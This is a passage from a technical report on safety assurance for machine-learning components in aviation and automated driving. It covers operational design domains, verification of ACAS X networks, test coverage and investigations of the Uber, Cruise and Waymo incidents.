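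α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

If three records give a condition scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and all the others give it 0, its overall score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. A program then reduces the influence of records close to conditions known to be outside the ODD until those conditions score below a set limit. Finally, the engineers use the records they set aside to choose the minimum score a condition needs to count as inside the ODD. They might choose it so that the method wrongly rejects at most 10% of conditions like those already recorded.

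Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance components. These are airborne systems, but the method needs only recorded conditions, so engineers could also use it for ground equipment. The true ODDs were known, so the researchers could check the reconstructions on a million artificial conditions. More than 99% of the conditions the reconstructions accepted were inside the true ODD. However, at the 10% setting, they recognised only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical-advice component and 46% for the horizontal-advice component. The recordings did not include large parts of the true ODDs.

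In another test, one region of conditions was treated as forbidden. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% of the test points in that region when it had no examples from there, and 0.55% when it did. It therefore works better when somebody already knows which conditions to exclude.

The main weakness of a reconstructed operational design domain (ODD) is that it describes where equipment has operated, not where it is safe. If a tool ran in fog, the ODD includes fog even if the tool performed badly in it. It also omits valid conditions that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the reconstructed ODD as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

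The method would also miss the change in the conflict-warning example. It removes near-duplicates before drawing the boundary, so the boundary does not reflect how often each condition occurs. The rare aircraft type would already be inside the ODD after 1,000 encounters, and an increase in its share of traffic from 0.1% to 10% would not move the boundary. However, the engineers keep the counts, so an assessor could compare them with current traffic separately.

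### Comparing a retrained model with the old one

If the provider retrains the model, the assessor needs to know which parts of the old safety case still hold. EASA expects a change-impact analysis, in which engineers assess and document how the change affects the requirements, design, verification and evidence of compliance.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method in which engineers mark in advance any claims whose evidence is incomplete or needs monitoring. After a change, they start with these claims, repeat automated checks where this takes little effort, and review the most important claims by hand. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) discusses two other methods that follow recorded links between parts of a system and claims in its safety case. One works only with a particular template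 for machine-learning components, and the other needs people to remove false alarms.

Links between the parts of a system and the claims about them are most useful when a change affects only some of those parts. If a programmer changes the code that reads aircraft altitudes, the links lead to the claims about altitude. Retraining can change every weight, so the links may lead to every claim about the model's performance. Claims about the hardware or the written fallback can remain, but the developer has to test the model again.

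*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing the new version with the old one, supported by repeated tests and a way to return to the old version. The comparison has to cover more than average scores. Suppose an old model gets 1,000 of 100,000 test cases wrong, and a retrained model corrects 500 of those errors but makes 300 new ones. The total falls to 800, but if the new errors all involve one aircraft type, the update has made the system less safe for that type. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns against releasing an update just because its average score is better.

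Repeated comparisons can also miss a gradual decline. If each new version is allowed to be up to 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by one percentage point and still pass every comparison. Developers can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one originally approved. For COAST, they would have to do this separately at each airport.

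### Deciding when to look again

A change-impact analysis begins only when somebody changes the equipment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which is for the US Department of Defense, calls for reassessment at regular intervals as well as after major changes or the discovery of possible new risks. It tells developers to define the intervals and triggering events in advance, but does not set them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists possible triggers, including new sensors, new users, incidents and a wider range of operating conditions. It recommends limited tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the system for more fundamental ones.

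A fixed interval can leave a problem undetected for years if it is too long, or waste effort if it is too short. Triggers avoid this only if somebody is watching for the right event. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and govern machine-learning systems in operation. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods.

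The EU rules for air traffic equipment require action in several situations, including major changes to the equipment. EASA must also order corrective action when it finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other equipment too. But a gradual change in traffic does not change the equipment, and it may not reveal a deficiency until something goes wrong.

A provider can use its service history to set a more precise trigger for reassessment. In the conflict-warning example, the record cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.3% multiplied by the rare type's share of encounters. If the safety case allows ten misses in a million encounters, the provider should reassess the tool before that share reaches about 0.33%. It would have to count encounters by aircraft type, which neither Article 7 nor EASA's criteria for major changes require.

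## Checking a finished neural network again

An assessor who re-examines an old component may find that its training records are missing and that traffic has changed too much for the component's service history to count as evidence. The network itself is still available, so the assessor can check some of its properties without repeating its development. Such checks work best if the developers trained the network to imitate something that people already accept as correct, because the assessor can then compare the two.

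The best-documented example comes from aircraft, where researchers have trained networks to replace the lookup tables of ACAS X, a family of systems that tell an aircraft how to avoid a collision when normal separation has failed. The same methods could help with ground equipment in which a network replaces an accepted table or calculation, as the network that reproduces the magnetic-field model does. They would help less with the conflict predictor for Zurich, because recorded flights give the right answer only for pairs of aircraft that actually flew.

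### The tables and their imitations

The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of uncertain steps. A computer then calculated the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation and stored the results in tables. In flight, the system looks up the situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal advisories depend on seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no manoeuvre is needed. Each of the five possible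 previous advisories has its own table, which covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 situations, or almost 90 million.

These tables take up several gigabytes, while one current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The most widely used imitation of the tables consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks matched 92 to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57 to 70% of the entries for turns. An overall score could hide this difference, as with the conflict predictor for Zurich. The comparison does not distinguish between kinds of error, so a weak turn in place of a strong one counts the same as a turn in the wrong direction.

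### Comparison at every point

Because a table is finite, a computer can run the network on every entry and record each mistake. A safety net stores the correct answer for every situation the network gets wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. (The safety shield for the shunting yard instead applied general rules to block unsafe actions.)

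In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They report the networks' accuracy but not the number of errors, which can be calculated from the accuracy and the size of the lookup tables.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
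| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Situations the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections to store | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit on the flight management computer. On a workstation, they took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce an advisory, and ACAS X needs only one per second.

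The finished vertical networks make more errors on average than the horizontal ones, even though the median error rate in trials of different designs was ten to a hundred times lower for the vertical system. The study does not explain this, but one or two poor networks among the nine vertical ones could be raising the average.

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally invalidate a test, but here the networks are meant to memorise a known table, and the test covers all of it. They argue that the finished system satisfies EASA's objective for a generalisation bound because it makes no errors on the table.

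The guarantee applies only to the situations listed in the table. A real encounter almost always falls between them, and the safety net rounds it to the nearest one. The horizontal table, for example, has entries for intruders 5,000 and 7,000 feet away but none in between, and its bearings are 9 degrees apart. The original ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring table entries, so the safety net can give a different answer even if every stored answer is correct. The safety net also cannot detect a mistake in the table or a wrong sensor reading.

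The simplified tables are also much smaller than the real ones would be. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), but the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range would take about 1.2 billion situations per network instead of 53,792. At the same error rate, each network would need about 4.2 million corrections, compared with fewer than 200 now.

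The networks may not save any memory in this demonstration. A plain table that stored only the correct advisory, using one byte for each situation, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the system's safety net. Christensen and colleagues expect that a more compact format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories in each byte would shrink the vertical table to about 17 MiB. They describe their work as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

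Boniol and colleagues propose dropping the network and converting each table into binary decision diagrams instead. These diagrams apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation and merge branches that lead to the same answers. The diagrams for one table of almost 90 million situations contain 483,638 nodes and reproduce every advisory exactly. This is a strong objection to using a network for this task, since a table complete enough to check the network everywhere may also be good enough to replace it. The safety net is more attractive when a network is already in service, because the provider can correct its known errors without retraining it. The provider would still have to assess the corrections as a change to the equipment.

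### Proofs over whole regions

Formal verification can check the inputs between table entries. An assessor specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. If the condition does not hold, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

Many verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose that a tiny network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and computes

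a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 0.5), y = a − b.

The assessor wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 0.8. Over the whole range of x, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, which shows only that y lies between −0.5 and 1. The verifier then splits the range into 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. The upper bounds on y become 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which proves the condition for every value of x. Testing could not prove this, because x can take infinitely many values.

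The difficulty is that the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Splitting one input into ten ranges gives ten parts, but splitting five inputs this way gives 100,000. Modern verifiers choose their splits carefully and also split on the behaviour of individual neurons. Even so, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) calls neural network verification an open problem. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are one of the competition's standard tests, with 186 conditions to prove or disprove. The rules allow six hours for the whole set, an average of less than two minutes per condition.

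Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that used such proofs. Its developers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. If they could not, they stored the table's answers for that box. The guarantee covered every point inside the boxes, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

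Verification can also find faults that a developer did not expect. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

A yes-or-no proof is hard to relate to the failure rate that an integrity level allows. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of an unsafe output. The method produced limits for ACAS Xu networks in tests where a branch-and-bound method always ran out of time. These limits depend on how often each input occurs, so an assessor would need evidence about real traffic before using them as a failure rate.

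A verifier checks only the conditions that somebody has written down. The network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. A proof about one output also doesn't show that a series of advisories will keep two aircraft apart. To show that, the verifier has to account for how the aircraft move. This is a separate problem with its own competition, described in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). Researchers have proved some properties of this kind for the simplified ACAS X networks.

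The verifier may also be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues award a verifier 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network once, but usually has to trust the verifier when it reports a proof.

Some of this work concerns ground systems. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam (2025), of NASA, studied formal verification for machine learning in runway configuration management, which means choosing the runways an airport uses and the direction of traffic on them.

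### Dividing the operating conditions into cells

An assessor can also check whether past tests covered the whole ODD, without a table of correct answers. One way is to divide each parameter's range into bins, as in the grid for the Zurich data, and treat every combination of bins as a cell. Seven parameters with ten bins each give ten million cells. EASA's guidance calls for coverage of pairs of parameters, which means only 21 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 2,100 combinations in total.

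*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to cover every relevant cell, after removing cells that cannot occur or do not matter. They tried it on the simplified vertical system, which has 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time to closest approach and nine for the previous advisory, or 55,296,000 cells in total.

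The largest reduction came from treating the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory as having one bin each. This left 100 × 32 × 60, or 192,000, cells. The researchers then removed situations in which the aircraft could not come within 100 feet of each other vertically in the time available. With the intruder in level flight and the other aircraft climbing or descending at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

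h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t),

where t is the time to closest approach in seconds. With ten seconds left, an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below is out of reach. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. The earlier simulations had not been designed for coverage, and the method produces a list of the missing cells that developers can turn into new tests.

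Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful. The vertical system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Because the reduction puts all previous advisories in one bin, a cell can count as covered even if only one of the nine networks has run there. The count also leaves out encounters with a climbing or descending intruder. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart could hide a serious fault. An aircraft that is below an intruder and descending is safe for the moment, but a faulty network might issue an advisory to climb.

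Full coverage would show only that each cell had been tested at least once. Stefani and colleagues make clear that it would not show whether the network behaved correctly there. It also would not show whether the tests contained the right proportions of common and rare conditions.

A companion study addresses these proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the distribution of the test data with a target distribution for each parameter. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

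D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the intended share of bin x and Q(x) is its share of the data. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. For relative altitude, the simulation data reached almost 90% of the bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude. The divergence was 1.04, and the researchers count anything above 0.5 as a failure. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good".

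The measures can also disagree the other way. If fog should make up 10% of the tests but makes up only 1%, the divergence is about 0.14, rated "good", while Cramér's V is 0.3, rated "poor". Stefani and colleagues sensibly require acceptable results on both. However, they used expert judgement to set the target distributions because they had no suitable record of real encounters. An assessor would need to check those targets, because the data could match them perfectly even if they were wrong.

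### From the trained model to the running code

Each of these checks might examine the trained model, while the equipment runs a converted version on a different computer. Computers round numbers, so even the order of additions can change a result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

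*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail for describing a model. The simplest contains only the mathematics. The next adds the number format, the third also fixes the order of every operation, and the most detailed also specifies how the processor carries them out. If two versions match at the most detailed level, their results are identical down to the last bit. Achieving that match takes a lot of work, so Valot and colleagues calculate how much difference is acceptable.

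If f is the correct value, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the deployed code's output, then

|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₁ − f| + |f₂ − f₁|.

One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 measurements at 16 points in time. Its largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which left about 0.44 for differences introduced by the code. The strictest of the other requirements left only 0.008. On an embedded processor, the code's output differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of that smallest margin. A second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, also passed on this processor.

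Both networks failed with 10-bit or 12-bit integers and passed with 16-bit integers. Valot and colleagues also list 14-bit integers as a failure for the loads network, although the error they give, 0.01, is below their limit of 0.015.

This evidence comes from comparing the two versions on 4,288 test cases for the weight network and 2,000 for the loads network. It does not cover all inputs, and the researchers leave a sound proof to future work. They also had to rebuild the weight network by hand in a design tool because none of the code generators they considered could handle one of its components.

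Rounding can change a borderline choice between two advisories, so the developers of a safety net need to repeat the full comparison with the table on the computer that will be used in flight. Preserving the original model's function does not replace the other checks, because the original may be faulty. An assessor also needs the original trained model, which the provider of an old system may not have kept.

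### Why images and speech are harder

A network that detects people on a railway line has no table of correct answers, because people can label only a sample of the images the camera might produce. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A second of speech recorded at a common rate consists of 16,000 numbers. Neither a full comparison nor a safety net is possible for inputs of this size.

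Formal verification can cover small changes to one photograph, but not every image of a person, because nobody can define those images as a region of pixel values. The assessor can still divide the ODD into cells by conditions such as distance, light and rain. However, a cell such as "dusk, light rain, 200 to 250 metres" contains a great many different scenes, and one test image is enough to count it as covered. The assessor can in principle also check the deployed code against the trained model for images, because the model is the reference. Valot and colleagues give formulas for object detectors, but their two experiments used networks with numerical measurements as inputs.

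In June 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a broader review, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*. It evaluates current verification methods and concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on monitoring systems in operation. The review project ended in September 2024, before the 2026 studies of safety nets and ODD coverage, but those studies use simplified systems and do not remove the need for such advances.

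Another report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows what an assessor might use when there is no reference. It describes a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Paul and colleagues assign the system the most demanding assurance level. Starting from the ways it could fail, they argue that engineers have specified the right behaviour, that the system follows the specification, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The argument depends on premises about, for example, the training data and the network's robustness, and each premise needs its own evidence. They acknowledge that the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical across different kinds of system.

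## Road accidents and recalls involving automated driving

Accident investigators start with the harm and trace it back to a fault, unlike researchers who study finished networks to find faults before anyone is hurt. Most of the public evidence about learned components failing in service concerns road vehicles, because companies run automated cars on ordinary streets and two US agencies publish their findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and makes nonbinding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can demand a recall.

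An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along the road in 2023, and cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, have repeatedly passed stopped school buses since 2025. In each case the software misjudged a situation, but the danger also came from the rules for how the car responded to that judgement and from decisions people made.

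Any claim that ISO 21448, UL 4600 or AMLAS would have revealed these faults is made in hindsight, since the accident itself shows which test to run. None of the three was available to Uber in March 2018. UL 4600 appeared in 2020, AMLAS in 2021 and the full ISO 21448 in 2022.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A modified Volvo controlled by Uber's software was approaching at 44 mph (about 20 metres per second), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's recordings.

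| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
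| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her past positions and then usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed she would travel along the traffic lane. It never correctly predicted her path across the road.

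At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to react, but it did not warn the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres between it and the woman.

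After the delay, the system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking force only gradually. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the system would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software had detected her early enough to stop. It limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. To stop in time at that speed, the software had to recognise the danger about 2.1 seconds before impact, and by then it had been tracking her for 3.5 seconds.

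A person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, so some classifier mistakes were to be expected. Discarding her past positions and delaying braking were errors in the system's logic. The requirements were also deficient because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A better classifier might have prevented this crash, but the same rules would still have applied to the next ambiguous object.

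Uber had also weakened the safeguards around its software. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking worked.

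The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did so. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had removed the second crew member less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

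In hindsight, the last stage of AMLAS is the most relevant, because it is where developers show that the whole system tolerates the component's expected errors. A simulated crossing in which the classification kept changing would very probably have shown the predicted path resetting each time. The search under ISO 21448 for situations that a function handles badly should also have included someone crossing between crosswalks, which is common. UL 4600 fits a test car with an operator less well, but a safety case for a car with no driver could not have relied on an operator to handle every emergency.

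More driving on the same route would have been a poor substitute. Uber's cars had already driven it about 50,000 times. If they hit no pedestrians on those trips, the formula for failure-free testing gives an upper limit of about six such collisions per 100,000 trips. That limit is almost no help in predicting what the software would do when somebody crossed in the dark.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed, and to allow hard braking to reduce an impact. It also restored Volvo's emergency braking and put a second operator back in the car. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is useful evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but its developers already knew the scenario the software had to pass.

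### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to the accident of 2 October 2023, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports, both of which left safety engineering practices out of scope. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

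An empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. A machine-learning component in the robotaxi predicted that she would leave the robotaxi's lane before the robotaxi arrived. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in the lane.

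The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the lane in time. But California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the car may have broken the law. The error was in the requirements, and a test of prediction accuracy would have counted the case as a success.

The pedestrian then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. Within a second, the robotaxi's software was no longer tracking her continuously.

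She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. This is consistent with a stopping distance of 3.8 metres from 18.4 mph when braking at 9 metres per second squared, which leaves about a third of a second for the system to react. Instead, the car sped up slightly, sent a braking command a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

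The front wheel of an automated car ran over a woman, and the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, having wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, it set off again to reach a "minimal risk condition", which here meant pulling over. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

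Exponent attributed the dragging to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so in the terms of ISO 21448, the design itself was insufficient.

The most serious fault was probably the rule that sent the car to the roadside, because it made the car move on the basis of an uncertain account of the collision that nobody had checked. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. The freight train with six detection channels only stops as its fallback, whereas Cruise's fallback also included pulling over, which needed its own evidence of safety.

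A search for unknown hazards under ISO 21448 might have missed the exact sequence of events. Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But asking the simpler question of how the car knows that nobody is underneath it before it moves after a collision would probably have exposed the dangerous rule. Any frontal collision with a pedestrian can leave someone under the car, where its body hides much of the area from its lidar. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle, so the developer would need to answer that question. Applying AMLAS, which covers one component at a time, might have improved the tracking but left the rule in place.

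Neither method would have changed how Cruise handled the incident afterwards. Its remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team worked it out only the following morning. Cruise says that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting with regulators. Regulators need to know what a vehicle did in order to reassess it properly.

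### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's cars often stopped but drove on too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting other road users' behaviour |
| 22 September | First known violation caused by the release |
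| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after wrong advice from a remote assistant |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall was adequate |

Waymo explains the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are meant to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had not caused the fault before. With the new prediction method, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then move off.

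This was partly a prediction error and partly a system logic error, because the rule about getting out of the way could override the requirement to stay stopped. An assessor who tested only the new prediction method might have found it more accurate than the old one and approved it. The fault appeared when an existing rule used the method's predictions.

The last stage of AMLAS would again have called for tests of the new prediction method in the complete car, which in hindsight were the right evidence. UL 4600 would have required an updated safety case for the new release. Repeated encounters with a stopped bus would probably have exposed the fault, but one encounter might not have, because the cars drove on only in certain circumstances. If a car drove on too early in 5% of encounters, testers would need 59 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

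Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles could not reveal the fault because the faulty release came out in August. Koopman had warned in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles would be evidence about different software, and Waymo's account of the cause confirms that they were.

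#### Violations after the fix

The filing reports 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions. It describes Waymo's testing of the fix only as "successful validation" before deployment. The Austin school district reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Installation of the fix took until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received it, but this cannot explain violations after that date. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

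One of the January cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software had stopped correctly before the assistant's error, but the system's design let that single wrong answer send the car past a bus with its red lights flashing.

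A component assessment under AMLAS would probably have missed this fault. A safety case for the whole vehicle under UL 4600 should have treated remote assistants as part of the system, and testing how accurately they answered such questions might have revealed the fault.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the November query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If 40 incidents had occurred in the nine weeks before and 60 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters.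 School holidays, fleet size and closer public attention would all affect the real comparison.

Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the actual figures because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The later violations show that Waymo's cars could still pass stopped buses, but opening the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the NTSB had confirmed the 25 March incident and added it to its investigation. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

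### Safety performance indicators

A safety case is usually complete before a vehicle goes into service, but some of its claims may turn out to be false. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, each of which connects one claim in the safety case to data from operation and consists of something to count and a limit. If the count exceeds the limit, the developer has a defeater, a reason to doubt the claim or the evidence behind it.

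They differ from general performance figures such as miles driven per crash. A developer may be unable to tell from a worsening crash rate which claim is wrong, and an important claim can be false even while the rate improves. The following indicators would fit the three cases.

| Claim in the safety case | What the developer could count |
|---|---|
| The car predicts the paths of people on the road | Objects near the car's path whose classification keeps changing |
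| The car does not move with a person underneath | Every movement after a collision before someone has checked |
| The car stays stopped for a school bus until its signals end | Early departures per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses |

Uber's indicator could have exceeded its limit long before anyone was hurt, because the software would have recorded changing classifications on ordinary drives. For Cruise, the limit should be zero, so a single event would reopen the safety case. Counting how often a car lost track of nearby pedestrians would have given more warning, since a car might lose track of many people without hitting any.

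The Waymo indicator needs a limit above zero if the safety case accepts a small failure rate. Suppose that the fleet meets 500 stopped buses a week and the claim allows one early departure in 1,000 encounters. The developer should expect 0.5 early departures a week. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the probability of three or more in one week would be

P = 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵ · (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%.

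Three events in a week would therefore be strong evidence that the claim was false. The developer should choose the limit in advance, because afterwards it is tempting to explain each event separately.

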